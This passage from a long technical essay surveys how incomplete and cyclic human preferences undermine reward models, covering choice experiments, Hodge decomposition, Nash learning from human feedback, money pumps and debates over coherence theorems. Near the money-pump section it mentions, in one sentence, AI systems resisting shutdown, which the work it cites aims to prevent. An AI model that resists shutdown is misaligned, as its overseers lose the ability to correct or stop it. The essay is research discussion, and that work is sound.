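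Responses to a personality questionnaire support the link with indecision. Among the third of participants with the most indecisive answers, 78% were consistent when they could defer and 47% when they could not. Among the most decisive third, the figures were 72% and 70%.

People can also defer for other reasons. In the first experiment, participants knew that they could try the headsets on before the final choice, so they had a reason to wait. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded 58 people who had deferred even when the menu contained only one headset, so they had nothing to compare. The second experiment offered no new information, but people deferred about as often.

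#### Leaving the choice to chance

People may also let a random device choose for them. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl offered choices between a lottery with known odds and a bet with unknown odds, and let participants leave the decision to chance. Half of the participants did so more than once, in patterns that do not fit complete preferences. In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a small payment for leaving the decision to chance. Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that about half of the repeat users were never willing to pay, which suggests that they could not decide. About a third were always willing, which suggests that they liked randomising for its own sake.

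Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, separated these motives more carefully. Their 218 participants bet on which of two shapes had the larger area, and could randomize between the two bets. For each bet, they also stated how high a lottery's chance of winning would have to be for them to swap the bet for it, and they could give a range instead of a single number. The researchers worked out which combinations of answers very general theories of complete preferences allow, and treated any other combination as a sign of incomplete preferences.

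Participants randomised in 63% of rounds. Indifference could explain 32% of these cases, because the person had put the chance of winning each bet at exactly one half. A taste for hedging could explain another 38%. No complete preferences in the class could explain the remaining 30%. This is a lower bound on the share due to incomplete preferences, since someone who cannot compare the bets may still give answers that a complete ranking would allow.

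Two of the pictures show how the number of attributes matters. One contained two squares and the other two rectangles, with almost the same areas in both cases. Participants found the larger shape about equally often, 58% of the time for the squares and 55% for the rectangles. With the squares, half gave exactly even odds for both bets and 32% gave at least one range. With the rectangles, only 18% gave even odds and 54% gave a range. A square has one side length to judge and a rectangle has two, so people seem to judge shapes equal more easily when there is nothing to trade off. All of these participants wanted to bet on the larger shape, though, so they had trouble judging a fact rather than deciding what they valued.

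#### Saying "I don't know"

The most direct way to find out whether people can compare two options is to ask them. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, had 639 people compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. Participants could rank one gamble above the other, rank the two exactly the same, or say they didn't know how they ranked them. To reward honest answers, the researchers told participants that an algorithm would learn from their rankings, ignore the "don't know" answers, and choose a gamble for them in a new comparison.

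Although 39% of participants answered "don't know" at least once, it made up only about 3% of answers, and "exactly the same" made up about 4.5%. Several checks suggest that people understood the difference between the two answers. When a gamble appeared against itself, 93% called the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. When the researchers hid one payment in each gamble and told a new group that the two hidden amounts were different, 36% said they didn't know. People also tended to use "the same" for gambles with similar payments and "don't know" for gambles whose payments were far apart.

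Each person also answered the same questions as forced choices. Intransitive patterns made up 4.0% of the cases tested under forced choice and 1.7% when people could decline (3.3% counting patterns that include a reported tie). Only 29% of the intransitive patterns under forced choice involved a pair that the person had called equal or unrankable, so most had some other cause, such as error.

People also reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had stated when they could decline. Reversals were most common on the questions where other people most often said "don't know" (correlations above 0.8). Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that reversals reveal incompleteness that people are unaware of, in which case 98% of participants would have incomplete preferences. A simpler explanation is that hard questions produce both more errors and more uncertainty.

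Switching between two options is weak evidence that a person cannot compare them, because they may be indifferent. In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) gave 308 people the same 15 menus of lotteries five times, without feedback, and let them defer at a small expected cost. They rarely deferred. By the last round, 57.5% chose as if they had a complete and strict ranking, nearly twice as many as in the first. About a quarter made choices that fitted a complete ranking across all 75 decisions, and about half of these people switched between options in ways that revealed indifference.

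These methods have different weaknesses. Halevy and colleagues object that people may defer a choice because they expect to learn something or like to keep their options open. They also object that Nielsen and Rigotti's payment scheme does not guarantee that answering honestly is in people's interest. Still, all the methods find a minority of answers that indifference explains poorly. The 3% rate is probably a poor guide to annotation, because gambles with two amounts of money are among the simplest things to compare. When Nielsen and Rigotti replaced some of the amounts with formulas containing unknowns, about half of the answers were "don't know".

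### One person with several priorities

The job-seeker cares about money and her parents, but has no fixed rate for trading one against the other. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model such a person as having several priorities. Each priority has a weight and gives a complete, transitive ranking of the options, but the person may be unable to combine these rankings into one verdict. The options in their model are rules for an automated system, such as one that allocates donated kidneys. Developers usually try to learn which rule a person wants by asking forced-choice questions about single cases. Flanigan and Si find two ways this fails.

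#### Priorities that concern the whole rule

Some priorities cannot be judged one case at a time. Suppose a rule must assign two equally useful goods, one after the other, to Ann or Ben. The person answering the questions puts a weight of 0.9 on equality and 0.1 on favouring family, and Ann is her cousin. Equality favours giving a good to Ann if Ben gets the other one, and to Ben if Ann gets the other one. Each question mentions only one good, so in the model these two considerations cancel, and only the preference for family is left. She leans towards Ann in both questions, and the learned rule gives Ann both goods. By her weights, that rule is worth 0.10, while giving each person one good is worth 0.95.

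Flanigan and Si prove that when the considerations cancel exactly, no method can recover the weight on equality from such questions, however many answers it has. When they cancel only partly, the leftover preference can point the wrong way or produce cyclic choices. The proof assumes that the person gives the same consideration to every possible decision about the other good. A real person might assume that Ben will get the other one, and her answers would then reflect that guess.

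Comparisons of chatbot answers may have the same problem. An annotator who wants a chatbot to be equally fair to two political parties across all its answers cannot express that preference by choosing between two replies to one prompt.

#### Conflict between priorities

The other failure can occur even if each priority applies to single cases. For any comparison, the model adds up the weighted evidence for each option separately. If the combined total is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If the total is large enough but the difference between the two sums is small relative to it, the person is in conflict. Otherwise she has a preference. The table applies these rules to the jobs and to the shopper's screwdrivers, with made-up amounts of evidence. It assumes a threshold of 0.01 for the total and that a preference requires a difference of at least a quarter of the total.

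| Comparison | Evidence for the first | Evidence for the second | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.40 | 0.40 | Conflict |
| A+ or B | 0.42 | 0.40 | Conflict |
| A+ or A | 0.02 | 0 | Prefers A+ |
| Red or blue handle | 0 | 0 | Indifference |

The model reproduces the small-improvement pattern. The raise adds 0.02 to the case for A+, the better-paid job, which is enough to decide the comparison with A but not enough to outweigh B's advantages. Flanigan and Si prove that the Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which both thresholds are zero and every priority applies to single cases, so only the difference in evidence matters. Because that difference is 0.02 whether A+ is compared with A or B, a Bradley–Terry chooser would pick A+ over A as often as over B.

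One study used simulated people to measure how much forced choices harm what a program learns. Each person had five priorities with random weights, and the program assumed that their choices followed the Bradley–Terry model. When conflicted or indifferent, the simulated people flipped a coin, followed their most important priority, or favoured the candidate most like themselves. The program's errors in the weights were between 14% and 24% of the largest possible error. Its decisions were much better, losing on average between 0.5% and 2.6% of the value at stake, because most decisions do not depend on the exact weights. In the worst single case, the loss was 17% to 39%.

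The evidence that real people experience such conflict is more limited. Flanigan and Si examined 20 interviews in which people talked through decisions about who should get a kidney, and found signs of indecision in 18, such as going back and forth or expressing discomfort. These signs do not show how people would resolve the conflict if they had to click on an answer.

### Ties, abstentions, partial orders and sets of utilities

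A developer could let annotators mark ties. Statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry model to allow this in the 1960s and 1970s, making a tie most likely when two scores are close. This helps when options are equal, but it doesn't separate "equal" from "cannot say". If the woman marks both A against B and A+ against B as ties, the model can place B halfway between A and A+ and treat the ties as near-equality. After a second clear raise, no scores with a tie band of fixed width can fit her answers, for the reason given earlier.

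If abstaining is the only alternative to choosing, people who consider the options equal will abstain too, so abstentions don't distinguish them from people who cannot compare the options. Separate buttons for indifference and inability to compare, as in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, can distinguish the two to the extent that people know which applies to them.

The program's treatment of abstentions also affects how accurately it learns the weights. Flanigan and Si ran simulations with 100 questions and moderately high thresholds for making a decision. The total error in the weights, which could be at most 2, was 0.34 when the program discarded abstentions and 0.014 when it learned from them. It was 0.16 with people who never abstained and always followed the Bradley–Terry model. Discarding abstentions does harm because they come disproportionately from close conflicts, which show where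 the balance between priorities lies. Nemotron-Cascade discarded comparisons that annotators had marked as similar, though it was training a reward model, not estimating weights.

In the same simulations, a single "undecided" answer worked almost as well as separate answers for indifference and conflict. A developer who only wants accurate weights may therefore not need the distinction, but a developer who wants an assistant that asks questions at the right times does need it. The simulated people abstained only when they were undecided, whereas real annotators might also abstain to save effort. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that this could reduce the benefit.

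A program could also learn a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. It can record A and B as equally good or record no relation between them, so it separates the two states. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends such representations because reward functions assume complete preferences. One of its suggestions is the CP-net, which stores rules such as "other things being equal, more pay is better" and leaves options unranked when the rules don't decide between them. There is some evidence that people behave this way. For most participants who deferred in the headset experiments, a model with a partial order explained the choices and deferrals better than a complete ranking did. In that model, people choose only if one option is at least as good as all the others. But the program needs data that show which pairs to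 leave unranked, and forced choices don't provide them.

Sets of utility functions can represent the same distinction numerically. In Robert Aumann's 1962 theory, a person has several utility functions and considers one option at least as good as another only if its value is at least as high under every function. Suppose one of the woman's functions gives more weight to pay and assigns A+, A and B values of 5.2, 5 and 3, while the other gives more weight to family and assigns them 3.2, 3 and 5. A+ has a higher value than A under both, so she prefers A+. B has the lowest value under the first function and the highest under the second, so she cannot compare it with either of the others. Two options are equally good only if their values are equal under every function.

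Truman Bewley's theory instead uses one utility and several sets of beliefs about what will happen, which must likewise agree. The two theories suggest different remedies, because information can narrow a person's beliefs but may not settle her tastes. Nielsen and Rigotti found that 36% of people who were certain of their beliefs still said "don't know" at least once, compared with 43% of those who were uncertain. When the researchers told new participants the exact odds, 37% did so. Most of the incompleteness for these gambles seems to come from tastes.

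A model should keep the whole set of utilities, not just the range of values for each option. In the example, A ranges from 3 to 5 and A+ from 3.2 to 5.2. These ranges overlap, so someone who saw only the ranges could not tell that A+ is better under both utilities. Reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer also lose this information unless they record how the scores of different answers vary together.

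Learning the set is harder than using it. If the woman consulted one of her two utilities at random for each forced choice, she would always choose A+ over A and split evenly on the other pairs. Two groups of people with one utility each would produce the same data, though none of their members might be undecided. To tell these cases apart, the developer would need repeated answers from the same person, or her own report that she could not decide.

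An assistant that has to act must still pick an option. Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, argue that any method of turning incomplete preferences into a complete ranking involves a normative choice. A cautious developer might rank each job by its lowest value, which puts A+ first at 3.2 and ties A and B at 3. Ranking by the highest value would give the same order, with A+ at 5.2 and A and B at 5. Both rules rank A+ above B, although the woman does not.

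## Repairing, keeping or questioning inconsistent preferences

A developer who finds a cycle or a gap in someone's preferences can turn those preferences into a ranking, model them as they are, or question whether a ranking was the right thing to look for. The results of these responses are easy to compare for the balanced cycle, in which people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each.

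### Changing as few preferences as possible

In niplav's graphs, an arrow from A to B stands for a preference for A over B. Repairing someone's preferences means editing the graph until it is a strict ranking, with exactly one arrow between any two options and no cycles. One method is to find the ranking that takes the fewest edits to reach, so that the person gives up as few preferences as possible. Adding or removing an arrow counts as one edit, and reversing an arrow counts as two.

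Reversing the arrow from C to A turns the cycle into the ranking A, B, C. Reversing one of the other arrows instead gives B, C, A or C, A, B, so three of the six possible rankings tie for the fewest reversals. These are the rankings of Condorcet's three voters, and each option comes first in one of them and last in another. The arrows are unweighted, so the three rankings would still tie if the majority for C over A were much narrower than the others.

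Gaps in preferences also produce ties. The woman with the job offers prefers A+ to A and cannot compare either with B, so her graph has a single arrow. An earlier draft by niplav, *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, finds three closest rankings for a graph like this, with B first, in the middle or last. If someone has no preferences at all, all rankings tie, so there are 24 closest rankings for four options and more than 3.6 million for ten.

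niplav later ran the method on every possible graph with up to five options. The counts imply that 28% of graphs with three options have a single closest ranking, compared with 16% for four options and 10% for five. niplav conjectures that the average number of tied rankings grows without limit as options are added, but did not manage to prove it.

Finding even one closest ranking is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to keep its running time below some fixed power of the number of options. A program can check all six rankings of three options, but 20 options have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings.

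### Hodge decomposition

Hodge decomposition starts from the strength of each preference, for example the log-odds of the choice. It gives each option a score so that the differences between scores fit these strengths with the least squared error. The remainder is the cyclic part, which runs around triangles of options or, if some comparisons are missing, around longer loops.

When people have compared all the pairs equally often, each option's score is the sum of its log-odds against the others, divided by the number of options. In the balanced cycle, A has log-odds of 0.69 against B and −0.69 against C, so its score is zero. B and C also score zero, so the cyclic part accounts for all of the log-odds. A score model trained on these choices also learns equal scores but discards the cyclic part. Hodge decomposition returns both, so a developer can tell the cycle from indifference.

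The strengths of the preferences affect the ranking when the cycle is uneven. Suppose people choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% and C over A 55%. The scores are then 0.22 for A, 0 for B and −0.22 for C, which puts A above C despite the narrow majority for C. But the cyclic part makes up 81% of the total squared log-odds, so the ranking A, B, C describes little of the data.

The calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of options, so doubling the options makes it take about eight times as long. It also works when comparisons are missing, but some of the scores are then only defaults. If the woman's one arrow has a strength of 1, A+ scores 0.5 and A scores −0.5, while B scores 0 because no arrow touches it. B therefore ranks above A, as it did in the score model trained on her forced choices, but there is even less basis for that ranking here.

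When the preferences come from several people, one of them can manipulate the result. In an example from niplav, three voters each rate two of the options a, b and c, scoring one 4 and the other 3, so that the ratings form a cycle and every option's overall score is zero. The voter who rated a 4 and b 3 could instead report 5 for a, 3 for b and 1 for c. The overall scores would then be 1 for a, 0 for b and −1 for c, ranking that voter's favourite first.

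### What each repair preserves

niplav compares the two methods by properties that a good repair should have, much as voting theorists compare voting rules.

| Property | Fewest edits | Hodge decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves a consistent ranking unchanged | Yes | Yes |
| Runs in polynomial time | Not by any known algorithm | Yes |
| Gives a single result | No | Yes, if the result may contain ties |
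| Keeps each consistent part in at least one result | No | No |
| Keeps a group on top if its members beat all other options | Yes | Probably |

The fourth property is that a repair preserves the parts of someone's preferences that are already consistent. If their preferences are consistent among fruits and among dairy products but not among foods in general, a repair should ideally leave the ranking of fruits alone. Both methods can fail to do this. In one of niplav's examples, Hodge decomposition reverses the only consistent preference in the graph. On small graphs, the method of fewest edits kept more of the consistent parts on average than Hodge decomposition did.

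No practical method can guarantee this property. Suppose someone has 20 separate cycles of three options and prefers everything in a higher cycle to everything in a lower one. The largest consistent parts of these preferences each contain one arrow from every cycle, so there are 3²⁰ of them. A ranking can keep at most two arrows from each cycle, so it contains at most 2²⁰ of these parts. Keeping them all therefore takes at least 1.5²⁰ rankings, or about 3,300, and this number grows exponentially with the number of cycles.

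niplav proves that the method of fewest edits has the last property in the table. Hodge decomposition had this property in tests on every graph with up to five options and on random graphs with up to 13, but it is still a conjecture that this holds for all graphs.

### Models that represent cycles

A developer who thinks the cycle is real may prefer to keep it. A pair model can represent the cycle, but it has to process every pair of answers, or 4,950 pairs for 100 answers. The general preference model, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, processes each answer once and turns it into a vector, a list of numbers. A fixed formula then combines the vectors for answers A and B into the log-odds of choosing A over B. Swapping A and B only changes the sign, so the predicted probabilities of choosing A over B and B over A always add up to one.

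In the simplest version, each vector is a point in a plane. The log-odds of A over B equal the two points' distances from the centre multiplied together and by the sine of the angle from A to B. An answer therefore beats those less than half a turn ahead of it and loses to those less than half a turn behind. If A, B and C lie a third of a turn apart, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If all three are about 0.89 from the centre, each of these wins has log-odds of 0.69, which reproduces the balanced cycle exactly.

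Points in the plane cannot represent a fourth answer, D, that people prefer to A, B and C, because D can only beat answers that lie within one half-circle, and no half-circle contains all three. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that vectors with more dimensions can represent this case, but that for any fixed number of dimensions there is a cycle whose members cannot all be beaten by a single answer.

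Their hybrid model adds an ordinary score to the cyclic formula:

log-odds of A over B = s(A) − s(B) + cyclic term.

In the balanced cycle, the scores are equal, so only the cyclic term affects the win probabilities. If D's score is 2 higher than the others' and the cyclic term never exceeds 0.8, D beats each of them at least 77% of the time.

Huang and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which one answer beats three others, which beat one another in a cycle. The models first learned to recognise the dominant answer, which raised their accuracy from 50% to about 75%, and then learned the cycle. The hybrid model finished the first stage sooner than a general preference model with vectors of length four and ended up more accurate. With vectors of length two, the general preference model did not learn the cycle.

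The gains on ordinary data were small. In most of RewardBench 2, a model must pick the best of four answers. With Gemma-2B as the base model, a Bradley–Terry model averaged 55.9%, the better of two general preference models 56.4%, and the better of two hybrids 57.6%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 70.1%, 70.1% and 71.0%. Removing a single design feature from the hybrids changed their averages by between −1.1 and +0.6 points, so differences this small are weak evidence for the cyclic term.

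Huang and colleagues emphasize the benchmark's questions with several equally good answers, where the hybrid beat Bradley–Terry by 2.0 points with the smaller base model and 1.0 with the larger. The reported scores for these questions are all multiples of 1/102. If there were 102 questions, the hybrid got two more right with the smaller model and one more with the larger. The benchmark also does not test for cyclic preferences, so the hybrid's higher scores may only reflect a more flexible model.

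A developer also cannot tell how cyclic people's preferences are from the sizes of the trained model's two parts. The parts separate the ranking from the cycles cleanly only if the vectors average to zero. In one trained hybrid they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic term may have absorbed some of the ranking. Hodge decomposition avoids this problem because it calculates the best-fitting scores first and counts only the remainder as cyclic.

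### Nash learning from human feedback

If a preference model contains a cycle, a language model cannot simply be trained to give the answer with the highest score. Nash learning from human feedback, proposed by Munos and colleagues in 2024, sets up a game between two policies, each of which gives every possible answer a probability. Each policy draws an answer, and a policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer to the other's. Training looks for the policy π with the best result against its strongest opponent π′:

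maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π over π′).

At the solution, people do not prefer any other policy more than half the time.

For the balanced cycle, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time. An opponent that always answers A then ties with A, wins two thirds of the time against B and one third of the time against C, which averages to one half. The same holds for an opponent that always answers B or C, and therefore for any mixture of the three. A policy that always answered A would lose two thirds of the time to one that always answered C.

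In the uneven cycle, with majorities of 70%, 70% and 55%, Nash learning's policy gives each answer with a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. It gives A 44% of the time, B 11% and C 44%. Hodge decomposition ranks C last for the same data, but Nash learning's policy gives C as often as A because C is the only answer that beats A.

If the majority for C over A grows from 55% to 60%, the shares of A, B and C become 40%, 20% and 40%, so the policy gives C less often even though more people prefer it to A. Voting theorists call this a violation of monotonicity, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the method's weaknesses. The paper identifies Nash learning with maximal lotteries, a voting rule from the 1980s, whereas standard reward-model training follows the Borda order.

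For the 100 people whose favourite came second, standard training always chooses B, while Nash learning always chooses A, which wins a majority against each alternative. Neither method splits its answers between A and B to reflect the 60 people who like A best and the 40 who like B best. Kim and colleagues point out that when one of only two options has slightly more than half the support, both methods always choose it, so a tiny shift in opinion reverses the result.

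One alternative is to give each answer a probability related to the share of people who like it best. Pairwise choices do not determine those shares, so the method first finds which shares are compatible with the data. It then chooses a policy that gives each group's favourite answer a probability of at least some fraction of that group's share.

Nash learning does well with the woman's job offers. She chooses A+ over A 95% of the time and splits evenly on the other two pairs, so any mixture of A+ and B is a solution, but no solution includes A. A+ and B are the jobs she would accept from the three, and the method does not have to rank them.

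In practice, Nash learning includes the usual penalty for moving far from the starting model. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) follows one such training process step by step. The first step amounts to ordinary reward training, where an answer's reward is its average log-odds of beating the starting model's answers. If the starting model gives A, B and C equally often, every reward is zero and the step changes nothing. If it gives A half the time and B and C a quarter each, C's share rises to just under 30% because C beats the most common answer, while B's falls to 21%.

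The average leaves out part of the preferences, and that part begins to have an effect at the second step. Koriyama and Liang prove that if this part is small, two steps capture most of its effect, which matters because each step takes a lot of compute for a large model.

They also object that Nash learning is pessimistic, because it prepares for the worst possible opponent even though a chatbot has no opponent. Their alternative repeatedly replaces the current answer, favouring answers that people prefer to it. For the balanced cycle, if the answers start with equal shares, this method also produces each one a third of the time.

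Huang and colleagues report larger gains from this kind of training than from the preference model alone. They start with only the hybrid's scores and phase in the cyclic term. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the resulting language model had a win rate of 46.8%, compared with 40.9% after similar training with a Bradley–Terry model and 42.1% with a general preference model. Training the larger Gemma-2-9B raised its win rate on another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, from 38.4% to 52.2%, compared with 48.8% for Bradley–Terry. GPT models judged these contests, so the results show that the method can improve answers by those models' standards, but not that the improvement came from representing cycles in people's preferences.

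### Money pumps

Money-pump arguments aim to show that a cycle is a fault in the person's preferences, and not only a nuisance for the developer. *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, opens with a professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A. The professor holds A, and a dean offers to exchange it for C in return for $20. The professor accepts, then pays another $20 to exchange C for B and another $20 to exchange B for A. The professor now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again.

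The argument assumes that the professor considers each trade separately and never notices the pattern. It gives a reason to break the cycle but not to break it at any particular point, since any of the three tied rankings would stop the dean. A loss also doesn't prove that anyone's preferences are cyclic. A committee of Condorcet's three voters, deciding each exchange by majority vote, would lose the same $60 even though each member has a consistent ranking.

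Other violations of transitivity are harder to exploit. Someone may be indifferent between A and B and between B and C, but prefer A to C. This person would not pay to exchange options they consider equally good, so the dean's scheme fails. Mongin therefore concludes in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* (2012) that the classic argument is not enough to defend transitivity. He regards a 2010 argument by Gustafsson, which replaces the options with lotteries, as the most interesting attempt to cover these cases. In the later book, Gustafsson sets out to defend every axiom of expected utility theory with money pumps, including completeness.

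### Whether gaps lead to losses

Some writers on AI safety argue that advanced AI systems will have complete and transitive preferences. They appeal to "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent either acts as if it maximises a utility function or follows a dominated strategy, one that leaves it with something worse, by its own preferences, than it could have had. They argue that capable systems would avoid such losses.

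In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley replies that no theorem proves this. Some of the cited theorems assume completeness, and others concern beliefs instead of preferences. The remaining argument is that an agent with gaps can be money-pumped. Suppose the woman holds offer A+. She has no preference between A+ and B, so she may trade A+ for B. She also has no preference between B and A, so she may then trade B for A. She ends up with A when she could have kept A+.

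Unlike the professor, she never has to make a trade that leads to the loss. Thornley proposes that she never choose an option worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up A+, she may keep B but may not exchange it for A. Following this policy never requires her to act against a preference, because she does not prefer A to B.

The policy complicates inferring preferences from choices. A woman who follows it will refuse A whenever she has B and has given up A+. An observer who recorded only the last choice would conclude that she prefers B to A, but her refusal depends on her having given up A+ earlier.

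A commenter on Thornley's essay called its title plainly wrong because the theorems exist and concern a kind of coherence. The commenter also found completeness reasonable and asked for a concrete example of a powerful, economically useful system that lacks complete preferences.

The most developed reply is *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by John Wentworth and David Lorell. They treat an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee in which each member has a complete ranking and can veto any trade. From best to worst, John ranks pizzas pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy, and David ranks them anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom. Both accept a trade from mushroom to pepperoni, but John vetoes trades from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes trades from anchovy to pepperoni. The woman's two utility functions have the same structure, with A as mushroom, A+ as pepperoni and B as anchovy.

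The two could agree to give up each of these vetoes with some probability. If they choose the probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before, the only change is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom, which both prefer. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with such gaps has an incentive to fill them, and that avoiding dominated strategies does lead to a utility function.

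In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replies that the veto rule causes the loss, not the gaps. An agent could instead reject any sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to a result that every member ranks at least as high and at least one ranks higher, then choose arbitrarily among the rest. Such an agent would trade mushroom for anchovy if it knew that pepperoni would be offered next. If it did not know, it would miss out on the pepperoni without realising it, and so would have no reason to change its preferences.

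Wentworth objects that real agents seldom know which trades they will be offered. Thornley replies that they can treat an uncertain future as a lottery. If there is a 50% chance that someone will later offer to swap pepperoni for anchovy, and the agent would accept, then taking the anchovy now gives it an even chance of ending up with either. Both acknowledge that a designer or training process that foresees the trades could also fill gaps in the preferences of an agent that does not.

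In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) defends gaps in preferences with theorems. Under Petersen's rule, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and picks one that none of the others beat at an earlier stage. With suitable planning, an agent that follows the rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about the future.

Petersen also examines whether the rule gradually turns the agent into one with complete preferences. Once a mule that cannot compare hay with water starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up. The mule still does not prefer hay, since it could equally well have chosen the water at the start. For agents that do not foresee all their choices, Petersen proves that no gaps in their preferences close unless new options appear. If they do, the number of incomparable options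 limits how far the process can go.

These results weaken the case for repairing gaps. They do not help the professor, because Petersen's theorems assume that the agent has no cycle containing a strict preference. Thornley also has a practical reason for wanting gaps. He hopes to use them to build AI systems that do not resist shutdown.

### The reasons behind the choices

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that preferences are the right place to start. A preference shows that someone ranks one thing above another, but not why. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty, beauty or health. They also argue that a developer who does not know these reasons is unlikely to predict someone's preferences about new options in a way that person would endorse.

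Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. The person first evaluates the options by each value separately. They then weigh the values against each other as far as they can, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, they choose based on the result. Modelling the person with a utility function means assuming that the second stage always ranks every option. They may not be able to do this if, in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' example, they must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

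An annotator's choices among three chatbot answers show how a cycle could arise in this way. Suppose the answers rank as follows:

| Value | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Brevity | B | C | A |
| Friendliness | C | A | B |

An annotator who always picks the answer that is better on two of the three values will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and none of these choices is a slip. The three rankings that tied under the method of fewest edits are the three rows of the table, so each repair lets one value decide. The arrows don't favor any of the repairs, but the annotator may have a reason to prefer one. They might say that accuracy comes first for a question about medicine and friendliness for a birthday message.

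To use this, a developer would need to know which values the annotator applied and how. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that choices alone may contain too little information. They suggest that language models could help, because they have learned from text how people use words like "helpful", though they still have trouble with concepts built from several parts. Developers could also ask people for their reasons, but some psychologists deny that the reasons people give caused their choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that these reasons can still justify a choice, and that an AI system should act on what justifies people's behaviour.

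They also recommend interpreting odd choices as a sensible use of limited time and attention, and giving more weight to choices made after longer thought. If the annotator compared C with A in a hurry but took care over the other two pairs, this weighting would favour the ranking A, B, C. They think that assuming people use limited time and attention sensibly may help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because it restricts the kinds of error a program can attribute to people. This is also a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann argue is unavoidable.

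Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose limiting reward models to narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. They think a general assistant should instead follow the standards that suit its role. People will disagree about those standards too, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want them settled by agreement among everyone with a stake in the system rather than by adding up preferences.

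## Whether networks infer an ordering from partial comparisons

Annotators compare only some of the possible pairs of options, and a model trained on their choices has to predict the rest. If its predictions for the pairs they didn't compare form an ordering, that ordering may come from the choices, the network's design, or the way training adjusts the network's weights.

### A score network on noisy and looped choices

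In 2022, an AI safety researcher trained a small network with the Bradley–Terry loss on choices between items in a list. After 20,000 training steps, the loss was close to zero and the learned utilities rose in nearly equal steps from the worst item to the best. When the researcher made 10% of the choices random, the network still recovered the right order. When the choices contained a loop, the network still gave every item a utility, but the utilities of the items in the loop were closer together.

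This network was a score model, so it had to learn an ordering. The test with random choices shows only that training found the correct one, which is easy. If half of the random choices are correct by chance, each item beats every lower item 95% of the time, so ranking the items by number of wins would give the same order.

This squeezing is expected when a score model is fitted to choices that contain a cycle. Suppose someone ranks five options from A to E but chooses D over B, which creates a cycle among B, C and D. Each of these three wins two of its four comparisons, so a score model trained equally on all ten pairs gives them the same score. Close utilities here do not show that the person values the items almost equally, as the researcher hoped they might, because the person may choose D over B every time.

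The researcher left open how many of the possible comparisons a network needs. A score model can work with very few. Once it has learned from neighbouring pairs that A beats B and B beats C, its scores put A above C. A pair model's design doesn't force that conclusion, so its answer for A and C is evidence about how networks learn.

### Transitive inference

Psychologists have long used the same test on people and animals. They teach the learner that A beats B, B beats C and so on, then present new pairs, such as B and D. Choosing by the implied order is called transitive inference, and children, monkeys, rats and wasps can do it.

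The training comparisons do not determine the answers for pairs the learner has not seen. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, point out that a learner that memorises the neighbouring pairs does as well in training as one that infers an ordering. The test therefore reveals the learner's bias, not its ability. Seven items, A to G, form six neighbouring pairs and 15 others. Those 15 pairs have 32,768 possible patterns of winners, all compatible with a perfect training record, and only one is an ordering.

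Of the 15 pairs, those that include A or G are too easy to count as evidence that a learner has inferred the ordering. A wins every comparison in training and G loses every one, so a learner can answer correctly by remembering "A wins" and "G loses". Researchers therefore pay most attention to pairs such as B and D, in which each item won some training comparisons and lost others.

In *AutoHebb*, Levine, van Dijk and Kay (2026) show how much the answers depend on the learning method. They tuned ten methods over many rounds, each with eight new items, so that a method trained on pairs of neighbouring items would also get the other pairs right. Accuracy on the difficult pairs ranged from 50% (chance) to 99% for the better of their own two designs. Their simplest network that could do the task stored one number per item and subtracted, as a score model does, although they had not required it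 to.

They also tested whether a method could join two chains. It first learned the order of A to D and the order of E to H separately, then trained on four trials in which D beat E. The best method ranked interior items across the two chains with 98% accuracy. This uses data efficiently, but it makes the ranking across chains depend on one comparison. Sixteen pairs have one item from each chain, so a single mistaken choice between D and E could reverse the other 15 answers.

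### Why small weights favour a ranking

Many settings of a network's weights can reproduce the same training labels. Common training methods favour the setting with the smallest sum of squared weights. Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024) prove in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference* that this tendency is enough to produce transitive inference in a broad class of pair models.

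The reason is easiest to see in the notation of Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*. They study networks that train only their last layer, on top of fixed random features. Such a network's output for A and B is positive if it predicts that A wins, and it has two parts:

output = r(A) − r(B) + t(A, B).

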